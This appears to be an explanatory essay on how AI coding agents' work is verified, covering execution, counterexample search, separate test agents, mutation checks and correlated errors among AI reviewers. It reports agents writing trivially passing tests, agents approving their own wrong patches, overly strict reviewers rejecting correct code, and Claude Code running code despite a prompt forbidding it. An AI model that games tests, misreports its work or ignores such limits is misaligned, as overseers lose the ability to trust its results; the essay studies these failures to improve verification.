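Reading code sometimes finds faults that running it misses, such as the miscount when two failed logins arrive together. An agent can see in the code that the handler fetches the count and writes it back in separate steps, but a test could repeat the logins thousands of times without hitting the right moment. After spotting the danger, the agent can write a test that forces the error by pausing one login between the two steps.

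A formal proof holds for all inputs, and a program checks every step of it. Such proofs used to be too expensive for nearly all software, but Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof still establishes only the property that somebody wrote down, so a proof about the web handler would not cover the mobile route.

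According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a verifier that runs code may need a separate environment for each project, and its tests may fail to separate good patches from bad ones. A verifier that only reads code is cheaper to operate but can be less reliable, and superficial features such as coding style sometimes sway it. Finding the right command to run can also be a problem, and Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* recommends listing the exact build and test commands in the project's instruction file so that Claude doesn't have to infer them.

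### Choosing what to run

A natural way to start checking a bug fix is to reproduce the failure with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) points out that the hard part is making the test fail on the old code for the right reason, since making it fail at all is easy. A test of the account lock might fail only because it misspells the address of the login page. The paper's system, e-Otter++, uses the output of a failed run to look up related code and then repairs the test. For 63.0% of the bugs in one benchmark, it produced a test that failed before the real fix and passed afterwards.

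Reproduction only checks for a failure that somebody has already described. To find other failures, a verifier can search for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the new code. For example, it might enter four wrong passwords on the web and a fifth on the phone, then try the right one.

In differential testing, the verifier runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and looks for differences. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends this for large migrations, where the old system already defines the right behaviour. The inputs can be random or a sample of real traffic. The team doing the migration has to filter out irrelevant differences, such as spacing, and keep a list of the changes it intended.

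*PatchBench* (2026), a test of how well agents repair security holes, gives an idea of how much comparing behaviour can add. One of its checks looks at whether a patch changes what the program does with harmless inputs. Removing only that check raised the apparent success rate by an average of 8.1 points. The researchers read all 18 patches by the coding agent Codex that had failed this check alone, and none of them fixed the hole.

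A difference isn't always a fault, however. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) stresses that somebody still has to judge the difference against what the bug report asked for. Comparing versions reveals unwanted changes but not missing ones. With the account lock, the mobile route should have changed but behaves exactly the same before and after, so the comparison shows no difference.

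Property testing starts from a rule that should always hold, and a library generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to break it. Osmani's examples include the rules that encoding a value and then decoding it returns the original, and that an account balance is never negative. An earlier post, *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026), adds that the library reduces any failing input to the smallest version that still fails, which makes the fault easier to locate. A property for the account lock could be that after five failed logins in a row, by any mix of routes, no route accepts the right password for 15 minutes. Generated sequences of logins would soon expose the mobile route, provided that whoever wrote the property had included that route among the possible actions.

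Random inputs are a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault affects a share q of all inputs, the chance that n random inputs hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A thousand random tests have about a 10% chance of finding a fault that affects one input in 10,000, and it takes about 30,000 tests to raise that chance to 95%. An agent that understands the program might find the fault in a few attempts.

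### Training a verifier to find counterexamples

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to do this for programming contests. Contest problems are short and precisely stated, and a solution must give the right output on a set of hidden tests. The researchers had a model write as many as 64 programs for each problem, then tried to pick a correct one.

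One way to choose among several programs is a vote that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Every program runs on the same inputs. For each input, the programs that produce the most common output each get a vote, and the program with the most votes wins. The vote works only if the inputs make right and wrong programs produce different outputs, and random inputs rarely do. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), 16 inputs from the benchmark's own tests led to better choices than 64 random ones.

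The trained verifier receives the problem and two of the candidate programs. It can run both and use the results to update its prediction of where they diverge. It then writes a small program that generates an input. Ma and colleagues collected about 60,000 successful sessions from a larger model and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model scored 1 if its input made the two programs disagree, 0 if they agreed, and −1 if the input broke the rules of the problem.

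The table gives the share of problems that the selected program solved when a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 64 candidates.

| How the program was selected | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.8% | 66.2% | 28.9% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| By a model that scores programs without running them | 61.9% | 68.0% | 29.3% | 13.6% | 32.8% |
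| By generated tests with expected outputs (CodeRM) | 68.4% | 71.4% | 31.3% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| By a vote on random inputs | 70.2% | 70.4% | 34.1% | 22.2% | 40.1% |
| By a vote on the trained verifier's inputs | 74.5% | 73.7% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 46.4% |

The model that only read the programs was hardly better than picking at random. It was a small general-purpose scorer with 8 billion parameters, so a strong model that reads carefully might do much better. On all five benchmarks, running the programs on random inputs achieved more than half of the trained verifier's gain. Searching for better inputs added 0.8 to 6.3 points.

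Training the verifier mattered more than its size. In a separate comparison on LiveCodeBench, a 235-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, and choosing among them at random solved 74.7% of problems. Using the same model as the verifier, without training it for that task, raised this to 79.5%, and the trained 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 82.4%.

The verifier also found an error that the benchmark had missed. In one problem, the goal is to get the highest total score by repeatedly removing neighbouring pairs of numbers, where each pair scores the difference between its numbers. Two programs had passed every official test, but given the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one returned 159 and the other 167. The second program did not require the numbers to be neighbours when they were removed.

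Contests suit this method unusually well. When two programs give different outputs for a problem with a single right answer, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Voting favors the majority's output, so if most of the 64 programs share a mistake, a test input that exposes it causes the correct programs to be rejected. A coding pipeline usually has only one version of a change to check, so someone has to decide what the right output is.

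### Who decides what the right output is?

If the implementer has misread the request, it may repeat the mistake in its tests. Suppose a bug appears only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may change how the function handles other lists and then test only those, so the patch passes its tests with the bug still there.

In *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), separate agents write the test and the patch. The test agent sees the bug report and the old code but never the patch. It submits a test, the command to run it and a description of the behaviour it checks. An ordinary program, the harness, accepts the test only if it fails cleanly on the old code, and the test agent has five attempts. The harness then freezes the test. A repair agent writes a patch, and the harness runs the test on it and returns the output. The repair agent can revise the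 patch up to five times but can't edit the test. It can submit a patch that fails the test if it thinks the test is wrong.

Tao and colleagues ran this on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bug reports, with a small open Qwen model as the repair agent. They varied the source of the tests and trained a better version of each agent. A test counts as valid here if it fails on the old code and passes with the project's real fix.

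| Source of the tests | Bugs with a valid test | Bugs fixed, original repair agent | Bugs fixed, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen, trained | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained model lowered performance by 3.9 points, even though they came from a separate agent and were executed. A wrong test can push the repair agent away from a correct patch. With the trained test agent, performance rose by 2.9 points.

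Stronger models also benefit, but less on harder bugs. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the share of fixed bugs rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, it rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although the benchmark's own tests would have raised it to 73.4%. Bugs in SWE-bench Pro typically need several tests to confirm a fix, but the test agent focuses on one behaviour per bug. The researchers think this explains the small gain, but they didn't test the explanation.

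These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from separating the agents. The system with a test agent used more computation than the baseline, and the researchers did not give a single agent the same extra time. They also note that separate contexts don't make the agents' errors independent. Two agents that read "lock an account after five failed logins" may both consider only logins through the web page.

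A precaution that takes less effort is to work out the expected result before looking at what the code returns. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that makes an agent try to break its own patch, up to three times, with a throwaway script based on the requirement. According to the prompt, wrong patches most often pass review because the reviewer takes the expected answer from the current code's output. If an agent ran the new mobile login, saw it succeed and recorded success as the expected result, its test would pass with the security hole still in place.

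### The same agent with and without execution

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of running code by comparing bug-repair agents that are identical except for whether they can run it. Each agent attempted the same 200 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from the related SWE-bench Lite. In one condition, the agent could run tests freely. In another, the prompt forbade running tests and the project's dependencies were missing.

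| Agent | Tasks | Fixed without execution | Fixed with execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | Verified | 73% | 75% |

The average gain from execution was 1.25 percentage points. Twenty-one attempts succeeded only with execution and 16 succeeded only without it, which gives a rough 95% interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.2, so execution could still have a modest benefit. Claude Code sometimes ran code despite the ban, but when the researchers blocked execution commands outright on the Verified tasks, it fixed 63% of them, compared with 67% when it could run anything. It also used less than half as many tokens without execution.

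Lin and colleagues found a likely reason for the small gain. Of the Claude Code and Codex attempts that failed the official tests, 81% to 100% had passed the agent's own checks, a false-accept rate of at least 81%. Even if every correct patch also passed, a pass would multiply the odds that a patch was correct by at most 1 / 0.81, or about 1.2. A team that was 60% confident in a patch before the checks would be at most about 65% confident after it passed.

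In the experiment, agents checked their own patches, using models that are now about a year old. The bugs were also easy to locate, since Claude Code and Codex edited the right file more than 95% of the time without running anything. A separate verifier that has to find a forgotten login route has a different task.

*FactReview* (2026), a system that checks the claims in research papers, does a job closer to the skeptic's. On 28 papers with published code, its rate of "false support" (wrongly backing a claim) rose from 6.5% to 8.0% when it couldn't run code. The rate was 7.6% when it could run code but had no plan directing execution towards the disputed claims, so most of the small benefit of execution depended on the plan. Some of the papers' code never ran successfully, which probably makes execution look less useful than it is when it works.

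Access to a tool also doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) examined reports from agents that had reviewed bug fixes. In 48 of them the agent relied on reading or reasoning by hand, and in nine it described running something. In the paper's smaller comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 33 of 44 bugs before review, 33 after review with special instructions and 32 after ordinary review.

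Running code doesn't cure needless objections either, since the overly strict GPT-6.2 Astra in Farrag's study was able to run the programs.

### Tests that would pass anyway

A test can pass without checking the claim it is meant to verify. freeCodeCamp's *How to stop letting AI agents fake their own tests* describes generated tests that assert something trivially true, so they pass whatever the code does. It recommends mutation checks, in which a tool deliberately breaks the code and checks that the test then fails.

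The implementer's two-second test of the account lock would fail a mutation check. If a tool changed the real setting from 15 minutes to 15 hours, the test would still pass, because it substitutes its own value. But a mutation check can only alter code that exists, so mutating the lock would not reveal that the mobile handler has none.

Verifiers' own tools need checking too. In one *VerifierBench* case, an agent wrote a program to check patches to Django and tried it on a correct patch, an incorrect one and an empty one. It gave the right verdict on all three, but it contained a faulty restriction on file names. The fault went unnoticed because the correct patch happened to change a file that the restriction allowed. Another agent's checker didn't have this fault, but its trial patches changed the same file, so they wouldn't have revealed it either.

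### Practice on the Claude Code team

According to Osmani, Claude now writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, so the team relies heavily on automatic checks. If a team can invest in only one kind of test, he recommends end-to-end tests, which operate the finished program as a user would. A test of one small function can pass while the feature is broken, because the agent can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test. An end-to-end test is less likely to miss such an error, and it can return a screenshot and the exact step that failed.

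For this to work, the agent needs tools to start the application, operate it and inspect the result. Osmani also recommends a feature map, which lists what users can do, how they get to each feature and what should happen. This is probably the most useful suggestion for the account lock. A feature map that listed both browser and phone login would direct the verifier to phone login, which was missing from the request, the plan and the implementer's report. Without the map, an end-to-end test of the web login would pass even though users with locked accounts could still log in through the phone app.

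Unreliable tests can undermine the process, because an agent learns to rerun a test that sometimes fails for no reason instead of fixing the code. When an agent keeps making the same mistake, Osmani suggests adding a written rule or a hook that blocks it. He favours property tests for checking agents' work because a library generates the cases, so they don't share the implementer's bias.

Anthropic's course *Give Claude a feedback loop* also separates checks during the work from the final verdict. The coding agent runs tests throughout a task and fixes the problems it finds. When it judges the task complete, a verifier with a fresh context can make the final check. Osmani cites internal tests in which a separate grader with written criteria improved success at generating structured files by up to 10 points. However, those tests come from a company that sells the product, and they measured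 file generation, not code review.

### Requirements that nobody can run

Tests cannot settle whether some requirements are met. Niko Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must appear prominently on every relevant form. A test can confirm that the warning is there, but its prominence is a matter of judgement. Other requirements could in principle become formal statements, but preventing the mistake may not justify the work of writing and proving them.

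Matsakis, who works at Amazon, lets an agent make the judgement but requires it to write an evidence file with its reasoning and the inputs it relied on, such as functions, tests or documents. An ordinary program, run with the project's other automatic checks, then confirms that the file exists and that the inputs still match the current code. If an input has changed, the check fails and an agent has to reconsider the requirement. The claimproof library does something similar with its file fingerprints, but Matsakis also keeps the reasoning, so a later agent can look for mistakes in it even when the code hasn't changed. He expects newer models to find things that earlier ones overlooked.

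His small tool Habeas Codicem applies this to requirements written in a project's documentation. The agent must include among the inputs any function labeled as implementing a requirement and any test tied to one. The tool also instructs the agent to ask a person before editing a requirement. If the agent follows that instruction, it can't pass the check by weakening a requirement without a person knowing.

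The automatic check doesn't assess the reasoning, so an agent could file a poor argument with accurate inputs and pass. The check also misses changes to code that the agent never listed. Suppose the evidence file for "the lock covers every login route" lists the web and mobile handlers, and somebody later adds a login for smart televisions. Neither handler has changed, so the check still passes. The team could prevent this by also listing the file that registers the service's routes, because adding a login route would change that file.

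## Do several reviewers find more than one?

A verifier with the error rates reported in TeamBench approves about half of the wrong changes it reviews, so a team may want to add a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on how often the second reviewer misses the same faults as the first.

In the earlier example of 100 changes, one approval raised the team's confidence in a change from 60% to 71%. The team adds a second reviewer with the same error rates as the first and merges only changes that both approve. If the two make mistakes independently, the second approval multiplies the odds by 1.64 again, from 2.46 to 4.03, and confidence rises to 80%. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, confidence stays at 71%.

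It is hard to make reviewers' errors independent because some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the wrong changes have obvious faults, which each reviewer misses 10% of the time, and the other half have subtle ones, which each misses 89% of the time. Each reviewer misses about 49% of the wrong changes overall. Even if two reviewers never influence each other, about 40% of the wrong changes get past both, compared with 24% if their errors were independent.

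| Second reviewer | Right changes both approve | Wrong changes both approve | Approved changes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 39.4 | 9.8 | 80% |
| Always agrees with the first | 48.6 | 19.8 | 71% |
| Tends to miss the same subtle faults | 39.4 | 16.0 | 71% |

In the last row, the second reviewer blocks about four more wrong changes and nine more right ones, so an approved change is no more likely to be right than before. This happens when the same faults are hard for both reviewers to find, even if they don't share training data or instructions.

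### The argument for specialists

The theoretical case for several reviewers uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Let B stand for whether a change is buggy, and let A₁ and A₂ be the verdicts of two reviewers. The entropy H(B) measures the team's uncertainty about B in bits. It is 1 bit if a bug is as likely as not and 0 if the team is certain. H(B | A₁) is the average uncertainty that remains once the team has read the first verdict. The mutual information is the reduction:

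I(A₁; B) = H(B) − H(B | A₁).

In the example, H(B) is 0.97 bits and the first verdict removes only 0.08 of them. For two verdicts together,

I(A₁, A₂; B) = I(A₁; B) + I(A₂; B | A₁),

where the last term is what the second verdict adds for a team that already has the first.

The argument then assumes conditional independence, which means that

P(A₁, A₂ | B) = P(A₁ | B) × P(A₂ | B).

In words, among buggy changes, knowing that the first reviewer missed the bug doesn't help to predict whether the second one missed it too. The same goes for false alarms among correct changes. Under this assumption,

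I(A₂; B | A₁) = I(A₂; B) − I(A₁; A₂).

The second reviewer adds the information its verdict gives about the bug, minus the overlap between the two verdicts. A reviewer that always agrees with the first adds nothing. Some overlap is unavoidable because both reviewers react to the same bugs, so each extra reviewer adds a little less. In the example, the second verdict adds 0.07 bits, for a total of 0.15.

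This is a reason to give reviewers different specialties, such as security and performance. If each reliably catches what the other misses, they could even do better than independent reviewers. But the mathematics doesn't show that specialists will behave this way, so somebody has to measure whether they do.

### CodeX-Verify's four specialists

Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, built a system called CodeX-Verify on this argument. Its four agents check correctness, security, performance and style. They are programs that search code for patterns, such as missing error handling or passwords written into the source, not language models. On 99 short code samples, the system caught 54 of the 71 buggy ones and wrongly flagged 14 of the 28 correct ones.

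The headline result, from a test of all 15 possible combinations of agents on 29 of the samples, was that four agents were 39.7 percentage points more accurate than one. The first column of percentages below gives the published averages, and the other two are calculated from the paper's results for each combination.

| Number of agents | All combinations | Combinations with the correctness agent | Combinations without it |
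|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 75.9% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 61.2% | 73.6% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 72.4% | – |

The overall average rises because larger teams are more likely to include the correctness agent, the only one that did well alone. In teams that already had that agent, average accuracy fell slightly with each agent added. The full system was 3.5 points less accurate than the correctness agent by itself.

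The accuracy figures are also low for a set made up mostly of buggy samples. The published rates imply that 24 of the 29 samples were buggy, so a program that labelled every sample buggy would have scored 83%, more than any of the 15 combinations. On all 99 samples, it would have scored 71.7%, compared with 68.7% for CodeX-Verify.

Rajan found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25 between the agents' scores and took this to confirm that they detect different bugs. But the theorem requires independence within the buggy samples and within the correct ones, which Rajan acknowledges being unable to verify. Scores can also be nearly uncorrelated because an agent rarely finds anything, and the performance and style agents, working alone, caught none of the bugs in the smaller test.

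Rajan also ran the system on 300 patches that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for real bug reports. It rejected 72% of them, gave warnings on 23% and passed 2%. Nobody had established which patches were correct, so these figures don't show whether the strictness was justified.

The test of combinations was small and provides little evidence about language-model specialists. But it shows that a low correlation between reviewers isn't enough, because each of them also has to find bugs.

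### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers tested the independence assumption in the 1980s, on programs instead of reviewers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the output most of them produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and was used mostly in safety-critical systems because writing a program several times was expensive. Cheap code from language models has revived interest in it.

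*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment with 27 versions of one program, written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the study. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

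Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them.

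Some of the common mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is zero, and forgot that it can also be 180 degrees.

Knight and Leveson estimated that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that ordinary testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leaves the common ones. Similarly, if the implementer's own tests in an agent pipeline catch the obvious faults, the reviewers could be left with the subtle ones, where they are most likely to make the same mistakes.

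The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson stressed that other applications might give different results. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

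### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Two copies of a model share the same training, so many teams use a model from another company as the reviewer. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides, recommends that Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review each other's code, on the grounds that a reviewer from the same model family can miss the same errors.

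Different companies' models still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time on questions with three wrong options. Two models with no publicly stated connection, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

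Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The nine judges came from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, φ was 0.391, which gives n = 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise n above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

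The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 91% of the time.

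The models judged sentences rather than code, and many of them are now old. People also disagreed about some of the items, so the majority answer may not always deserve to count as correct. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed, but disagreement explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Suppose the two reviewers in the 100-change example had an error correlation of 0.39, for both right and wrong changes. Two approvals would then raise confidence that a change is right to about 76%, roughly halfway between the confidence from one approval and the confidence from two independent approvals.

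Coding agents also tend to fail on the same work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models 280 series of 20 requests from the histories of real Python projects. On the first attempt, all ten models failed to complete the same 16% of the series, and all ten completed another 16%. If the models failed independently, we would expect fewer than one series in either group. The overlap mostly reflects differences in task difficulty, but it still means that switching to another model often won't get a failed task completed.

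### When the reviewers themselves are weak

Cuadron and Gupta also had each of the ten models review 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and for each wrong one, the set included a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time.

Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These results are far worse than Farrag's with recent models on short functions. The requests here were for changes to whole repositories, and the wrong code came from agents that had treated their work as finished, so its mistakes had already passed those agents' own checks.

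Diversity can't help much when reviewers are this weak. If each of two reviewers accepts at least 77% of wrong code, at least 54% of it must pass both, however different their errors are. If a reviewer approves 95% of correct changes and 80% of wrong ones, as large a gap as the study found for any model, its approval multiplies the odds that a change is correct by 1.19. Doubling the odds would take about four independent approvals of this kind.

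### Pairing two models on the same work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares pairs of reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4 and a fresh session of Claude reviewed them with the same instructions. A program counted how many of the planted errors their findings matched.

| Reviews | Planted errors matched |
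|---|---|
| Claude once | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| GPT-5.4 once | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52%) |
| One review from each | 85 of 150 (57%) |

Pairing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review found 21 more errors than two Claude reviews. But a single GPT-5.4 review did as well as two Claude reviews, so some of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer. The mixed pair beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by about four points, which could be chance.

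Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46% of the errors that either had found, less than the 52% to 59% shared by two sessions of the same model. But if the two models had found errors independently of each other, together they should have found about 96 instead of 85.

Other features of the experiment make the size of the mixed pair's advantage hard to judge. The headline pair was among the best of the session combinations that Song could have compared. The material was in Korean, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in that set in English. Because the matching program looked for Korean keywords, it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. On the code alone, Claude had a slightly better balance of errors found and false alarms than GPT-5.4, so the mixed pair's advantage may be smaller for software than for the whole collection.

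Reviewers from another company can also raise false alarms of their own. Across all the models, 9.4% of the cross-model reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often a claim that a real feature or tool didn't exist. (The classification relied on keywords, and nobody checked it by hand.)

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured the effect on the final program. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version. The table shows how many final programs passed hidden tests.

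| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The pass rate depended mostly on which model reviewed, rather than on whether the writer and reviewer were different models. About 90% of programs passed when Claude reviewed, whichever model wrote the draft, compared with about 84% when GPT-5.5 reviewed. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three programs and broke 13.

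Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but Claude working alone did slightly better and cost about half as much, at $0.23 per problem compared with $0.44. A team with access to both models could have just had Claude write the code. Part of the damage came from letting the reviewer replace the program. If the reviewer had only been able to object, somebody could have tested the draft before discarding it.

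### A cross-provider pilot

Evidence from real development work is less controlled. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a pilot in which Claude and Codex reviewed each other's answers to questions about an existing codebase, on topics such as architecture, missing tests and security. Each of the 20 answers received one review.

A separate Claude model then checked each review against the source code, without being told which model had written what. It judged that eight of the 20 reviews (40%) contained at least one finding that would substantially improve the answer. The 95% interval is wide, from 19% to 64%, because there were so few cases.

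Claude's reviews of Codex met this standard in two of ten cases, and Codex's reviews of Claude in six of ten. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the questions also differed between the two groups. The pilot had no reviews by a model from the same company, so it can't show that using another company's model made a difference. It also didn't measure whether any code improved.

Its most useful lesson is that the software around a reviewer can accept a failed review as complete. In tests with artificial failures, an earlier version of the system did this even when the reviewer had received only 1% of the material, because it required only a clean-looking verdict. Xu and Chen later found that the system also accepted verdicts from reviewers whose process had ended with an error. A second approval of this kind adds no information, and a team that counted it as independent confirmation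 would become more confident for no reason.

Reports from individual projects are harder to interpret. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada, 2026) describes a website built by Claude Code. Codex then reviewed it in a fresh context, looking for faults. The reviews found serious problems, including a bug that recorded a project's documentation as missing and lowered the project's score when a temporary server error kept the site from fetching it. But the reviewer differed from the builder in both model and context, so either difference could explain why the reviews worked. Yoshimi and colleagues say that the procedure doesn't formally establish independence.

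The same difficulty affects claims that two models find different problems. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a test in which Codex and Claude Opus reviewed the same commit. Each reported problems that the other missed, ten in total. But the models had different permissions and budgets and, more importantly, nobody ran either one twice. Two runs of the same model often differ, as they did in Song's experiment, so a team needs to compare repeat runs before it can attribute the difference to the model family.

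### More agents on the same budget

A larger team can also do worse than one agent, especially if it has to divide a fixed budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and a matched computing budget. In one kind of team the agents worked separately, and in the other three they debated, reported to an orchestrator or did both.

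On real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did worse on average:

| Design | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.2% |
| Orchestrator and direct messages between agents | 51.1% |
| Orchestrator | 50.6% |
| Agents that debate | 49.4% |
| Separate agents, outputs simply joined together | 44.4% |

Each figure averages results from eight models, but each model attempted only 20 bugs per design, so differences of one or two points mean little. The separate agents are the most clearly behind, and their design has an obvious weakness because nothing compares their answers or chooses the best one.

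Teams of agents scored 57% to 81% higher than a single agent at financial analysis, where they could study company filings, news and costs in parallel. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, they scored 39% to 70% lower.

Across all 260 configurations, the number of agents had no measurable effect by itself. Teams tended to help less on tasks where a single agent already did well, and the researchers estimate that the benefit disappears once that agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough because their formula explains only a little over a third of the variation in new configurations. TeamBench also found the largest gains from teams on tasks where a solo agent scored badly.

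The agents in this study mostly shared the work rather than reviewing it. A team that pays for an extra reviewer usually leaves the implementer's budget alone, so it avoids some of the loss. But the comparison still matters, because the money for three more reviewers could instead pay for a stronger implementer, more attempts or better tests.

### Giving reviewers different evidence

Another way to make reviewers' errors less alike is to give them different information. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites a September 2026 experiment with 2,880 simulated scenarios. Several models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. The scenarios came from only 48 templates, so the exact numbers may not carry over to code review.

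The account lock example shows why the evidence reviewers receive can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose Claude, GPT and Gemini each review the diff and the original request. The diff changes only the web login, and the request doesn't mention the phone app. All three could read every line carefully and still approve the change. Assigning them to security, correctness and performance might not help, because they would still receive the same files.

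A team would do better to give one reviewer the diff, have another search the repository for every place that checks a password, and have a third try to log in to a locked account from the phone app. All three could use the same model and would still share its blind spots, but the second and third would not depend on the diff to learn that the mobile route exists.

A team can check whether its reviewers miss the same errors by recording each reviewer's verdict separately and noting which changes later turned out to be wrong. Suppose one reviewer approved 40% of the wrong changes and another approved 30%. If their misses were independent, both would have approved about 12% of the wrong changes. If the actual figure is close to 30%, the first reviewer also missed nearly everything the second missed, and using both is hardly safer than using the second alone.

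## Does it help to have a critic challenge the reviewer?

Reviewers that work separately never have to defend their findings. If one objects to something harmless in the account lock, the implementer may "fix" it and break working code, as some of the proposed fixes in Farrag's study did. A critic checks the review before the implementer acts on it, and can remove false alarms and add faults that the reviewer missed. A critic can also accept the reviewer's findings too easily, and then two agents appear to have confirmed something that neither established.

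### How Adversarial Review works

Qiu and Gill designed their protocol, Adversarial Review, around three agents: a main agent that writes the code, a reviewer and a critic.

1. The main agent writes a version of the code and a log of what changed. The code then stays frozen until step 5.
2. The reviewer reads the code and writes a review, which ends by approving the code or asking for changes.
3. A critic with a fresh context reads the same material and the review. It considers whether every reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any, and ends with "agree" or "disagree".
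4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer answers with a new review and the critic judges again, for up to five rounds.
5. The main agent receives the agreed review and edits the code. The new version goes back to step 2.

Freezing the code keeps the main agent from acting on an objection that the critic is about to refute. The process ends early only if the reviewer finds nothing wrong on its first attempt and the critic immediately agrees. If the reviewer raises a false alarm and the critic persuades it to withdraw the objection, the agents must still go through another round, even though the code may be fine.

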